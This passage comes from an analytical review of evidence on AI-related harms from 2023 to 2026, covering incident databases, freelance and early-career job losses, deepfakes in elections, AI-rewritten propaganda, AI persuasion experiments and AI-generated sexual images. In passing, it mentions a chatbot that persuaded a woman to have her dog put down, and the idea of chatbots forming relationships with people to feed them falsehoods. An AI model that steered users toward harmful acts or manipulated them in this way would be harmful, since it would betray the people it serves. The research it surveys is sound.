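### Which way the errors run

All these records depend on somebody noticing a harm, linking it to AI and telling a journalist. Most of the resulting errors make the count too low. Victims of fraud keep quiet, and so do employees who use ChatGPT against their company's rules. The Incident Database's editors draw mainly on English-language media, so they are unlikely to hear about a scam in a Vietnamese village. One entry can also cover many events, as when a news story combines several related cases.

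Covert operations also lower the count, and they distort the picture of who is responsible, because skilled operators are more likely to stay out of the newspapers. The finding that most misuse took little skill therefore partly reflects which culprits get caught, and there's no good way to measure how much.

Both databases define an incident as an event, so they leave out harms that build up slowly. Among these harms, Li and colleagues mention the decline of critical thinking, psychological addiction and isolation. The Turkish pupils' weaker test results would be missing too. Li and colleagues acknowledge that slow harms fall largely on users, so a fuller record would probably show more victims among them.

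A few errors inflate the totals somewhat, though by much less than unreported cases reduce them. The Incident Database accepts near misses. About 15% of the entries in Marchal and colleagues' table are research demonstrations, which usually injure nobody. Where Li and colleagues couldn't establish whether harm had occurred, they assumed it had. When a chatbot persuaded a woman to have her dog put down, for example, they coded the incident as though the advice had been wrong. The press's preference for stories about deepfakes and celebrities mostly affects the proportions, making fake videos look more common relative to dull failures than they are.

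An event that killed thousands of people would reach the newspapers, although investigators might take a long time to discover that a chatbot had contributed. The records are therefore much better evidence that no such event happened in 2023 than of how much fraud or harassment there was.

The trend is harder to interpret than the count for any one year. If 1,000 events had deserved an entry every year from 2022 to 2025, and journalists had reported 9% of them in 2022 and 36% in 2025, the database would show a rise from 90 to 360 with no increase in harm. That is almost exactly the rise it does show. A constant number of events is an extreme assumption, since many more people were using the tools by 2025. But growing press attention certainly makes the curve too steep, though it doesn't inflate any single year's count. Delays in adding events partly offset this, because the newest year is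 always the least complete. The first figure for 2023 was about a sixth below the revised one.

Better data would have to come from sources other than the news. Airlines pool anonymised safety data so they can learn from problems that reporters never hear about, and Marchal and colleagues want something similar for AI. Hoffmann goes further and asks governments to require incident reports that include details of the system involved.

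## Effects on paid work

A copywriter whose clients stopped sending her work in 2023 would not appear in any of these databases, because there was no event for a journalist to report. Economists have a better chance of detecting losses like hers, because they have records of jobs and pay from before ChatGPT, an exact release date, and a large comparison group of workers whom the new tools barely affected.

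### What "exposed" meant

Two forecasts from March 2023 shaped the debate. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) estimated in *GPTs are GPTs* that language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of about 80% of American workers, and at least half the tasks of about 19%. Later that month, economists at Goldman Sachs wrote that generative AI could expose the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs worldwide to automation. Many people took this to mean 300 million lost jobs.

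Eloundou and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, called a task exposed if a language model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time a person needs to do it without lowering the quality. They deliberately did not separate tasks where the model would help workers from tasks where it would replace them, and they did not predict how soon anyone would adopt it. The Goldman Sachs economists did separate the two. They classed about 7% of American jobs as likely to be replaced and 63% as likely to be complemented, meaning that AI would take over some of the tasks and leave the worker in place.

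The 19% figure is also less certain than it looks. Eloundou and colleagues had people and GPT-4 rate 19,265 tasks from a US government database of occupations. They gave full weight to tasks that ChatGPT alone could speed up enough to meet the study's threshold, and half weight to tasks that would need extra software. Based on the human ratings, only 3% of workers were above the 50% exposure mark when tasks needing extra software got no weight, compared with 49% when those tasks got full weight. The raters knew language models well but were unfamiliar with most of the occupations, and barbers were rated as fairly exposed.

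Even a correct rating of a job's tasks is little help in predicting employment. Suppose a translator can do a job in half the time and halves her price. She will be as busy as before if her customers order twice as many translations, but will have half as much work if they order the same number. The outcome depends on customer demand, which a list of tasks doesn't measure.

### Freelancers

The earliest evidence of effects on paid work came from websites where clients hire freelancers for short jobs. A client who used to pay a freelancer for product descriptions can stop by not posting the next job, whereas a firm that wants fewer staff writers has to dismiss someone or wait for a resignation.

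*The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) uses the work histories of about 80,000 freelancers on Upwork, one of the largest freelancing sites, from January 2022 to April 2023. It compares freelancers who offered writing, editing and proofreading with those in less affected lines of work. After ChatGPT came out, the first group's monthly jobs fell by 2% and their monthly earnings by 5.2% relative to the others. Designers and illustrators had almost the same relative drops, 2.1% and 5.2%, after DALL-E 2 and Midjourney arrived in 2022.

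The 2% figure is probably much too low. Hui and colleagues also found that a writer's chance of starting any job in a given month fell by 1.2 percentage points, about a tenth of its previous level, and that writers who did find work took about 4.7% fewer jobs. Together, these changes imply that the number of jobs fell by roughly 14%. The discrepancy comes from the formula. Economists often use logarithms because a change in a logarithm is approximately a percentage change, but zero has no logarithm, and most of these freelancers had no new job in a typical month. Hui and colleagues used a substitute that accepts zeros, but its results can't be read as percentages when the data contain this many of them. The earnings figure has the same problem, and would change if they had counted income in cents instead of dollars.

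Read this way, the Upwork results are much closer to those in *Who Is AI Replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2024), which examined more than a million clients' job posts on another global platform from July 2021 to July 2023. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for writing and coding jobs that were easy to automate had fallen by 21% compared with posts for jobs that needed more manual skills. After the image generators appeared, posts for image work fell by 17%. Demirci and colleagues also found that the remaining posts attracted more competition, which lowered a freelancer's odds of winning any one of them.

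On Upwork, freelancers with higher past earnings or more past jobs lost at least as much work as others, and more on some measures. Hui and colleagues suggest that weaker writers may have used ChatGPT to close the gap in quality, while the best ones kept charging more. They had no data on who used ChatGPT, so this explanation is a plausible guess.

The sums were small for most people. The average freelancer in the Upwork data earned around $200 a month there, so a 15% fall would cost about $30. The loss would be serious for someone who lived on this income and lost half of it. Clients who got free product descriptions were better off, and neither study compares their gain with the writers' loss.

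### What the comparison can get wrong

Both studies use difference-in-differences. Suppose writing jobs on a platform fall from 1,000 a month to 850 after ChatGPT's release, while jobs in unaffected fields fall from 1,000 to 950. The market seems to have shrunk by 50 jobs per thousand, so the method attributes only the other 100 lost writing jobs to ChatGPT. This estimate is right only if writing jobs would have fallen at the same rate as the others without ChatGPT.

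Demand for writers and bookkeepers might have diverged even without ChatGPT. If companies cut their marketing budgets in the winter after its release, writers would lose more work than bookkeepers, and Hui and colleagues would wrongly count the difference as an effect of ChatGPT. Their estimate could just as easily be too small. ChatGPT also helps with work in the comparison group, which narrows the difference between the groups, so they regard their estimate as a lower bound. They collected the profiles in April 2023, so anyone who had closed an account by then is missing. They also could not see whether people who lost work on Upwork found it elsewhere.

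The freelance results hold up fairly well against rival explanations. Before ChatGPT's release, writers and the comparison group had followed similar trends. The drop remains when Hui and colleagues compare the writers' results with those from the same months a year earlier, which rules out ordinary seasonal swings. The image generators provide the best evidence, because it would be quite a coincidence if something else had affected illustrators from the spring of 2022 and writers the following winter, by about the same amount each time.

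### Faster work inside firms

While freelancers were losing commissions, experiments found that ChatGPT helped other workers. In early 2023 Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang, economists at MIT, gave 453 college-educated professionals short writing tasks like those they did at work, such as press releases and sensitive emails, and let a randomly chosen half use ChatGPT. That half took about 40% less time, and graders who didn't know who had used it rated their work about 18% higher. The weaker writers gained the most.

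*Generative AI at Work* (2023), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, studied 5,179 customer-support agents at a software company. The company introduced an AI assistant in stages, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with those still waiting. The assistant suggested replies during live chats, and agents who had it resolved 14% more problems per hour. Novices improved by about a third, while the most experienced agents hardly improved. The company started using the assistant before ChatGPT was released, so this is evidence about the technology more than about the year this report covers.

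These results are compatible with the freelance losses. An agent who resolves 14% more problems per hour needs about 12% fewer hours to resolve the same number. The company can use that time to answer more customers or answer them better, or it can hire fewer agents. The experiment ended before it was clear which the company chose. Freelancers also risk losing work because their clients can use ChatGPT themselves.

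Noy and Zhang's 40% time saving also applies to a task they picked because ChatGPT is good at it. If a worker spends three hours of a 40-hour week on such tasks, a 40% saving is 72 minutes, or 3% of the week. That happens to be the average saving Danish workers reported.

### The national figures

Those Danish figures come from the most careful test of whether any of this affected pay. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, extended the survey described earlier to 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, in the same 11 occupations, and linked the answers to government records of earnings and hours. They compared workers whose employers encouraged chatbots with those whose employers did not. Chatbots had no measurable effect on pay or hours in any of the occupations, and the data ruled out an average effect larger than 1%. A later version, *Still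 Waters, Rapid Currents*, follows workers until two years after ChatGPT's release and rules out effects above 2%. It finds that people who took up chatbots were moving into better-paid occupations where the tools were more useful, though too few had moved to change average earnings.

Researchers from the Budget Lab at Yale and the Brookings Institution asked whether the mix of occupations in the United States had changed unusually fast in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse* reports that the mix was changing slightly faster than it did after the arrival of computers or the internet, but that the faster change had begun before ChatGPT. If AI were destroying jobs at scale, the share of people working in occupations highly exposed to it should have fallen, but it hardly moved. The share of unemployed people who came from those occupations did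 not rise either. The researchers cautioned that their test would detect widespread disruption but could miss smaller effects that were just beginning.

National employment figures could miss severe job losses in a small occupation. About 160 million Americans have jobs. If one in a thousand of them, 160,000 people, wrote short commercial texts for a living, and a fifth of those writers lost all their work, the 32,000 losses would be a disaster for the trade but would lower national employment by only 0.02%. The official estimate of the monthly change in American payrolls has a margin of error of more than 100,000 jobs in either direction. Many freelancers aren't on a payroll, so even a perfect payroll count would leave them out.

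A steep fall in writing jobs on a freelance site is consistent with a flat national average. The flat average is good evidence against the mass unemployment some people feared in 2023, but it cannot rule out harm to some workers.

### Young workers by late 2026

Three years on, the argument had moved from freelancers to people at the start of their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP for a sample of between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month, up to June 2026. To test an earlier forecast against what followed, it sorts occupations into fifths using the exposure scores that Eloundou and colleagues published in 2023.

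Total employment in the sample rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and even the most exposed fifth grew by about 4%. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of these young workers in the two most exposed fifths was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three. That gap was 15% in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap.

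Here too, the loss is hard to see in the average. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and 57% of them were in the exposed occupations at the start. If employment among young workers in those occupations had kept pace, total employment would be at most about 1.2% higher. Total employment grew by 6% over the three and a half years.

Employment of young people fell because firms hired fewer of them. Dismissals and resignations did not increase, and base pay hardly changed. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do a task for them, judging by a classification of conversations with Anthropic's Claude. In occupations where people mostly use it as an aid, employment of young people held steady or grew.

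Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused all this. Critics have offered other causes, including rising interest rates, which Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google pointed to. Rates began rising in March 2022. One way to test such an explanation is to see how much of the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations remains after allowing for it. The table does this for workers aged 22 to 25 at firms whose records go back to 2018.

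| Allowing for | Gap in employment growth, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points |
| Working from home | 15 points |
| Share of graduates in the occupation | 9 points |
| All three together | 8 points (not statistically significant) |

Interest rates look like the weakest of the rival explanations. The occupations most sensitive to them, such as those in construction, tend to have little exposure to AI, and the gap kept widening long after rates peaked. However, the measure of sensitivity is based on the years before 2020, when rates mainly affected goods-producing industries, so it may miss some of their effect on office work.

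Education is harder to dismiss, since controlling for it halves the gap. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates, so it is difficult to tell whether AI is responsible or something else that affected graduates, such as the schooling they missed in the pandemic. But AI may also harm graduates because of their education, if language models are best at the kind of written-down knowledge that universities teach. In that case, controlling for education removes part of AI's effect.

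The most serious rival to AI as an explanation for the fall in junior hiring is remote work. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, argue that a beginner is worth less to a firm when nobody is nearby to supervise and teach her. They assembled 243 million records of new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. The occupations that are easy to do from home are largely the ones exposed to AI, with a rank correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean an identical ranking. Considered alone, each kind of exposure predicts a fall of about 5 percentage points in the share of new hires who are junior. When Lambert and Schindler include both in the same calculation, the effect of remote work remains and the effect of AI shrinks sharply, often until they can't distinguish it from zero.

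The timing also supports them. David Deming, in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, points out that the relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that the exposed occupations were already declining then. According to their figures, these occupations had boomed during the pandemic and were back at their earlier relative level by November 2022. If this were only the end of a boom, the decline should have stopped there, but it continued for more than three years.

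They also ran Lambert and Schindler's calculation on the ADP data, as closely as they could, and exposure to AI still predicted a decline. Young workers have lost ground even in exposed jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. The loss was largest in the states where people use Claude most. These results aren't conclusive, because the two teams use different data and define "junior" differently, but they make it unlikely that remote work explains all of the decline.

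The direction of the gap is more certain than its size. Larger firms are overrepresented in the ADP sample, and for 2022 to 2024 the Census Bureau's American Community Survey shows a gap of only about 2 points between the most and least exposed fifths, compared with 13 in the sample. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap above 20 points. The Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on early-career jobs either, which is another reason for caution. Earnings records of people in work don't include those who were never hired, but a hiring freeze should have shown up in the total hours of workplaces that adopted chatbots, and it didn't. Denmark may be different, or the effect may come later there. On present evidence, AI accounts for some of what has happened to young Americans in office jobs, but nobody can say with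 much confidence whether it accounts for most of it or a small part.

### Whether the freelancers were an early sign

In some ways the freelance losses of 2023 look like an early version of what later happened to young employees. Writing and coding were hit first, and software development is now one of the occupations where employment of young workers has fallen most. Every job on Upwork is a new hire, so clients cut back by not hiring, and firms in the ADP sample have cut back on beginners in the same way. A market made up entirely of new hires should react years before one where most people already have a contract. Hui and colleagues chose Upwork for roughly this reason, and Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*, a commentary on their study, warned that conventional employment statistics might not reflect the early adoption of AI.

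Experience and a good record did not protect freelancers, but experienced employees have so far been safe. One likely reason is that a freelancer sells a finished piece of text or code, which a client can compare directly with a chatbot's output. A senior employee is also paid for knowing the customers and how the firm works, and for noticing when the finished piece is wrong. A beginner's work is closer to the freelancer's because it consists of self-contained tasks that someone else specifies and checks. If this explanation is right, the Upwork data did indicate the kind of task at risk, but a 2023 forecast based on them would have overestimated the risk to senior employees.

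The evidence that generative AI caused the freelance losses is also stronger than the evidence that it caused the later losses among young employees. The freelance losses followed two separate releases within months, in groups that had previously followed the same trend as others. The young employees' losses built up over years in which interest rates, remote work and the aftermath of the pandemic were also changing. The odds that the freelance losses were an early sign of the young employees' losses are somewhat better than even. The freelance results are not a basis for expecting mass unemployment, and payroll data still showed no sign of it by June 2026.

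## False images, false news and elections

People noticed false pictures at once, while the effects on employment took years to appear in the statistics. Swaying public opinion was the most common goal in the misuse cases from the first year, and many commentators expected the new tools to fill elections with lies. Three fakes from 2023 became the standard examples, though they are evidence about different things.

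### The Pope, the Pentagon and the Slovak recording

In March, a Midjourney image of Pope Francis in a long white padded jacket spread around the world, and many people took it for a photograph. Nobody lost anything by believing it. The image showed that a cheap image generator could now fool people scrolling past. Those people had no reason to look closely, so it is poor evidence of how they would have treated a picture that mattered to them.

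On 22 May, a picture that appeared to show smoke rising beside the Pentagon spread on Twitter through accounts with paid verification badges, one of which posed as a Bloomberg news feed. American share prices fell by a few tenths of a percent and recovered within minutes, and the local fire department announced that there had been no explosion. Share prices move that much on most trading days, but the timing suggests that some traders, or programs that trade on headlines, reacted before anyone had checked. Bloomberg's name probably influenced them as much as the picture did, and an old photograph of another fire might have worked just as well.

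The third fake was an audio recording that surfaced two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election of 30 September. In it, Michal Šimečka, leader of the pro-European party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss rigging the vote with the journalist Monika Tódová. The conversation never happened, and both quickly denied it. But Slovak rules forbid the media to discuss election news just before a vote, which made the recording harder to debunk. It spread through social networks and chain emails, and tens of thousands of people heard it, according to Kőváry Sólymos (2023), in *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax*. Šimečka lost to Robert Fico, who had promised to end military aid to Ukraine. The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election* (2023) said the fake had swung the election.

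### Whether the recording decided the vote

De Nadal and Jančárik (2024) argue in *Beyond the deepfake hype* that the recording probably did not change the result of the Slovak election. People who believed it had often cited Šimečka's lead in the exit polls. De Nadal and Jančárik reply that the polls understated Fico's vote because many of his supporters distrust pollsters and refuse to answer them. Exit polls also question people who have already voted, and by then the recording had been circulating for two days. If it had changed their votes, the exit polls should have shown Fico ahead.

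Fico's victory also had many other causes. Websites and social media accounts had been spreading pro-Kremlin stories in Slovakia since at least 2010. Almost four in five Slovaks saw Russia as a traditional Slavic brother, and the war had brought an energy crisis and many refugees. Only 18% of Slovaks trusted their government, and more than half already believed false stories about election manipulation. Many of the people most willing to believe the recording therefore had other reasons to vote for Fico.

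The size of the audience makes a decisive effect even less likely. Fico's party finished about five percentage points, or roughly 148,000 votes, ahead of Šimečka's. To produce that margin, the recording would have had to move about 74,000 people directly from one party to the other. If only tens of thousands heard it, nearly every listener would have had to switch. The audience may have been larger, since prominent politicians helped spread the recording and nobody can count the people who received it in private messages.

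*The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation* argues, by contrast, that the recording played a key part in getting disenchanted voters to turn out for Fico, but calls its analysis speculative because data were lacking. De Nadal and Jančárik don't claim that the recording had no effect, and they have no data on how listeners voted either. The recording's origin also remained in doubt. A prosecutor rejected the police's first conclusion and ordered a new inquiry, and CEDMO's *How AI-generated content influenced parliamentary elections in Slovakia* reports that the police were to investigate a third time. It also reports that AI-generated disinformation did not significantly interfere in Slovakia's two election campaigns of 2024.

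### What fact-checkers recorded

The best count of such fakes for 2023 comes from *AMMEBA* (Dufour, Pathak and colleagues, 2024), a study by researchers at Google and several fact-checking organisations. Over two years, 83 trained raters reviewed 135,838 English-language fact checks from around the world, the oldest dating from 1995. They finished in November 2023, within two weeks of the end of ChatGPT's first year.

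The raters took each fact-checker's verdict as correct and recorded how the false claim worked. About 80% of recent claims depended on a picture, video or recording. Some pictures had altered or invented content. Others, often genuine photographs, had a false description, such as a picture of a Singapore hotel captioned as a hotel in Kenya. A third group contained false statements written as text.

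AI-generated pictures made up a tiny share of altered and invented images until early 2023. Their share then rose steeply, and by November they were nearly as common as pictures edited with ordinary software. But false descriptions remained the most common way of misleading people with pictures throughout, and altered or invented images were the least common. If altered or invented images made up a fifth of all misleading pictures, for example, and AI produced 30% of that fifth, AI pictures would be 6% of the total.

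The share of false claims that relied on images kept falling after AI pictures arrived, as video became more common. AI pictures may therefore have replaced other fakes instead of adding to them. The study can't settle this, because fact-checkers can check only a limited number of claims a week. Their output might have stayed much the same even if the number of false pictures online had doubled.

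Fact-checkers also choose what to check, and their interest in AI changed during the year. Dufour and colleagues measured this with a "Hype Index", the average number of fact checks per picture. If ten organisations debunk the picture of the Pope and one organisation debunks each of nine other AI pictures, the index is 1.9. The index for AI pictures rose sharply in early 2023, then soon fell to about the level for other edited pictures.

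This affects how much of the rise in AI pictures we should believe. Repeated debunkings of the Pope picture don't inflate the rise directly, because the study counted each picture only once in calculating shares. But fact-checkers who were excited about AI may also have investigated trivial AI pictures that they would otherwise have ignored. The share of AI pictures was still high in late 2023, after the burst of duplicate checks had passed, so much of the growth was probably real. This is not certain, because the index would also have fallen if fact-checkers had spread their efforts over a growing number of AI pictures.

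Other errors lead to undercounting. Raters could mark a picture as AI-generated only if the fact check identified it as such, so some apparent AI pictures went unmarked. The detailed sorting covered only pictures, so it would have missed a cloned voice like the one in Slovakia.

*"Image, Tell me your story!"* (Tonglet, Moens and Gurevych, 2024) describes a smaller collection of 1,676 images that fact-checkers in India, Kenya and South Sudan examined between 2019 and 2023. The share of fabricated images stayed low and stable, and real images in a false context were the most common kind every year. The labels are rough, because GPT-4 assigned them from the text of the fact-checkers' articles and "fake" included older digital art, such as a giant skeleton that an artist had made for a competition.

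The studies' different comparison groups help reconcile the two results. Dufour and colleagues compared AI pictures with other altered pictures, a group small enough that a modest number of new fakes makes a large difference, while Tonglet and colleagues compared fabricated pictures with everything the fact-checkers had examined. The countries may also differ, and the English-language fact checks in the Google study came disproportionately from large American sites.

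### The argument that the fears were overblown

A low share of AI pictures fits the argument of *Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) that generative AI would have modest effects at best on the spread of false information. The paper addressed each of the usual fears, that AI would produce more misinformation, make it more convincing and tailor it to each reader.

They argued that demand limits how much misinformation people consume. There was already far more of it online than anyone read, and most of it was free. The average internet user saw very little, while a small group of strong partisans and people who distrusted institutions sought it out. AI doesn't give people more time to read or make more of them partisans, so additional false articles would mostly go unread.

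The supply of AI-written news grew during 2023. NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites, had found 49 sites filled largely with AI-written articles by May and more than 600 by December. Many such sites exist to earn advertising money. Others spread propaganda, and *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examines one of these before and after it adopted a language model.

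The site, DCWeekly.org, posed as an American news outlet but belonged to a Russian influence operation. Until September 2023 its operators copied articles word for word, mostly from the right-wing site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. On 20 September they began using OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite stories from Fox News and Russian state media with the slant they wanted. The change is easy to date because some articles were published with the model's notes still attached, including a note that the text favoured Republicans and Trump.

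The site's daily output rose to 2.4 times the earlier level, even compared with its busier months before the change, and its articles covered a wider range of subjects. To see whether quality had suffered, Wack and colleagues tested ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period on 880 Americans. Readers moved towards an article's main claim by about the same amount for both periods, and found the site equally credible. The operators may have changed other things at the same time, but AI probably accounts for much of the growth.

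The output figure doesn't refute the argument about demand, because more articles don't mean more readers. The way the operators used the articles is a bigger problem for that argument. Most of the articles probably served to make the site look like a real newspaper, which they could do even if hardly anyone read them. The operators then used the site to plant more than a dozen invented stories. One claimed that President Zelensky of Ukraine had bought luxury yachts, and tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, repeated it on social media.

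Simon, Altay and Mercier responded to the fear of better fakes by arguing that propagandists already had Photoshop and that most people get their news from mainstream outlets, where they wouldn't see the fakes. They added that AI could also improve reliable journalism. Using earlier research, they calculated that because reliable news is so much more common, the appeal of misinformation would have to grow 20 to 100 times more than that of reliable news to tip the balance toward misinformation. But a false story can ruin someone's reputation or start a riot even while reliable news remains far more popular overall.

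Early experiments suggest that AI made propaganda cheaper to produce but not more persuasive. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) compared text from GPT-3 with six real articles from covert campaigns that originated in Russia or Iran. The AI text was highly persuasive, and sometimes matched the originals when a person edited the instructions or picked the best results. The experiment had 8,221 American participants (Stanford HAI, *How Persuasive is AI-Generated Propaganda?*), so a large difference would have been hard to miss.

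Simon, Altay and Mercier also discussed the "liar's dividend", the benefit a politician gets from dismissing a genuine recording as fake. They thought this benefit depended less on the technology than on whether people already trusted the politician. Donald Trump had questioned the authenticity of the *Access Hollywood* tape years before ChatGPT was released.

The last fear was personalisation. They replied that reaching people costs more than writing the messages, that targeted political advertising has small effects, and that a language model has little information about the person it is addressing. They expected these effects to stay small because persuasion is difficult. In a footnote they mentioned that chatbots might one day form relationships with people and then feed them false information, but set this aside as speculation.

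### Persuasion by conversation

Experiments with later models have weakened the claim that persuasion is too difficult for AI to have large effects. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with increasingly skilled people. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text with an AI or a human persuader. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something unrelated to politics.

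| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion against the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| The debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The researchers tried to give them every advantage, letting them choose the topics, paying them for about eight hours of preparation and offering prizes of up to £1,000. In the coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations. Even then, no debater's estimated effect was as large as the AI's average.

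The AI's main advantage was the amount of information it supplied. Its replies averaged 294 words and started almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. In a separate test, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

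Simon, Altay and Mercier were partly right. The AI was more persuasive mainly because it supplied more material faster, which gives little support to the old fear of messages tuned to each reader's personality. But they were wrong, or at least too confident, to expect the effects of persuasion to remain small. An average shift of about 13 points after 15 minutes is large by the standards of political advertising.

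The experiments are weaker evidence about 2023 than about later years. Most of the AI models tested were released long after the first year, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that early systems were on average no more persuasive than people. The participants had also agreed to hold the conversation, whereas a voter can ignore a message from a stranger. A propagandist still has to get people to start talking, which is much less of an obstacle for a company whose chatbot those people already consult every day.

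### The elections of 2024

In 2024, countries with nearly half the world's population held elections, which tested the previous year's warnings. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined all 78 cases that the magazine *Wired* had collected from elections around the world.

In 39 of the 78 cases, they found no intent to deceive. A Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to speak to voters, and Venezuelan journalists used AI-generated presenters to protect themselves from their government. Of the other 39 cases, four were financial scams that used politicians' faces and 35 were political deceptions.

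Kapoor and Narayanan then estimated that each deceptive fake would have cost at most a few hundred dollars to make without AI, for example by hiring an actor or a video editor. Simpler methods were also far more common. Someone slowed down a speech by Kamala Harris so that she seemed to slur her words, and someone else cut the word "not" from a speech by the Indian politician Rahul Gandhi, so that he appeared to predict his opponent's victory. In the United States, the News Literacy Project found such "cheap fakes" seven times as often as AI-generated content.

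The cost estimates explain why AI made little difference to these particular fakes, but cost could still matter in other cases. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received a phone call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* reports that the man who made the audio spent 20 minutes and $1. Saving a few hundred dollars on one recording hardly matters to a campaign, but saving that much on each of a thousand different recordings would matter a good deal. The consultant who ordered the call faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges, which may have discouraged imitators.

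Seventy-eight cases is a surprisingly low number for a year of elections worldwide. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that their collection may have gaps, but a separate German Marshall Fund list, started in September 2023, reached only 133 cases. Both lists, like the incident records from the first year, include only cases that somebody noticed.

Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, also looked back at 2024 and concluded that the predicted large effects had not occurred and that traditional sources of influence had mattered more. They had predicted this outcome, as had Kapoor and Narayanan, so both pairs were assessing their own forecasts. But other observers reached similar conclusions. Bruce Schneier told PolitiFact that AI had not driven either of two major false stories before the American vote, one about immigrants eating pets and the other about relief after two hurricanes.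 The 2023 forecast did well, at least for elections. Kapoor and Narayanan caution that their reasoning best fits close contests between well-organised parties, so it is less certain in countries where one side controls the media or where, as in Slovakia, few people trust the media.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Interviews with people who make or fight political content in Taiwan and India help explain why there were so few convincing deepfakes. In *Generative Propaganda*, Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) found that attention to deceptive deepfakes had obscured a broader use of AI for persuasion and distortion, which people adopted mainly for efficiency. Influencers and political consultants often made their use of AI obvious, which lowered their legal and reputational risks.

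State propagandists have also adopted the tools for routine work. The Diplomat's *For Beijing's Foreign Disinformation, the Era of AI-Driven Operations Has Arrived* (2025) relays OpenAI's account of a campaign in which Chinese operatives used ChatGPT to write comments attacking a Taiwanese game about resisting the Communist Party, and then an article claiming that the game had met with a widespread backlash. A pro-Russian campaign called Operation Overload produced 587 pieces of content in eight months, most of them with AI tools, according to research quoted in Reader Supported News' *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*. Neither example shows that the content changed anyone's mind.

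Cheaper production may still draw more groups into spreading propaganda. An investigator quoted in Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) said that AI had lowered the cost of entry enough for many more firms to offer propaganda services. Meanwhile, the American government was cutting the offices that exchanged information with companies about propaganda campaigns. With fewer people looking for these campaigns, a lower count in later years would be weak evidence of less activity.

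In October 2025, Ireland had a case much like Slovakia's. Days before the presidential election, a fake news bulletin on Facebook announced that the candidate Catherine Connolly had withdrawn. She won by a very wide margin, but nobody can tell from the result whether the bulletin lost her some votes.

The election evidence so far consists mostly of pictures, videos and recordings made for a large audience. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert operations already use AI to exchange messages with individual voters. Even if such a campaign worked as well as the experiments suggest it could, the collections used to judge the 2024 elections would contain almost none of these exchanges, because the messages would be private.

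## Sexual images of real people and of children

The warnings of 2023 were more accurate about sexual images than about elections. By that autumn, evidence supporting them had come from a forum for child abusers, two schools, and the web traffic of "undressing" services, which use AI to make fake nudes from photographs of clothed people. Most later counts are higher, though the most alarming of them turned out to measure something else.

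### The evidence from 2023

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity that finds child sexual abuse images online and works to remove them. In September 2023 its analysts found 20,254 AI-generated images posted in one month to a single forum on the dark web, a part of the internet that ordinary browsers don't reach. They picked out 11,108 that might be criminal. The Decoder's *Experts report alarming rise in AI-generated child pornography content* reports that twelve analysts spent 87.5 hours reviewing these, or about 28 seconds per image. According to IWF's *‘Worst nightmares’ come true* (2023), 2,978 broke UK law, and 2,562 of those were realistic enough for the law to treat them like photographs.

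Some of the images showed real children. Offenders had made them from pictures of past victims and from ordinary photographs of clothed children found on the web. Each of these images has a victim, even though the abuse it shows is fabricated.

The forum existed for people who want such material, so its contents aren't evidence of how common the material was elsewhere. The study also covered a single month and had no earlier count for comparison. IWF's *AI-generated child sexual abuse* lists only 51 web addresses with illegal AI images outside the forum in all of 2023. Offenders had clearly started using the new tools by then, but the public rarely came across the images.

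The evidence about adults comes mostly from web traffic. *A Revealing Picture* (Lakatos, 2023), a report for the research company Graphika, found that 34 undressing services drew more than 24 million unique visitors in September 2023. Business Insider's *There's been a creepy rise in people using AI apps* (2023) noted that Similarweb supplied the figures. The figures show wide interest more than harm, because someone who tried three of the sites may count three times, and a visitor may leave without making anything.

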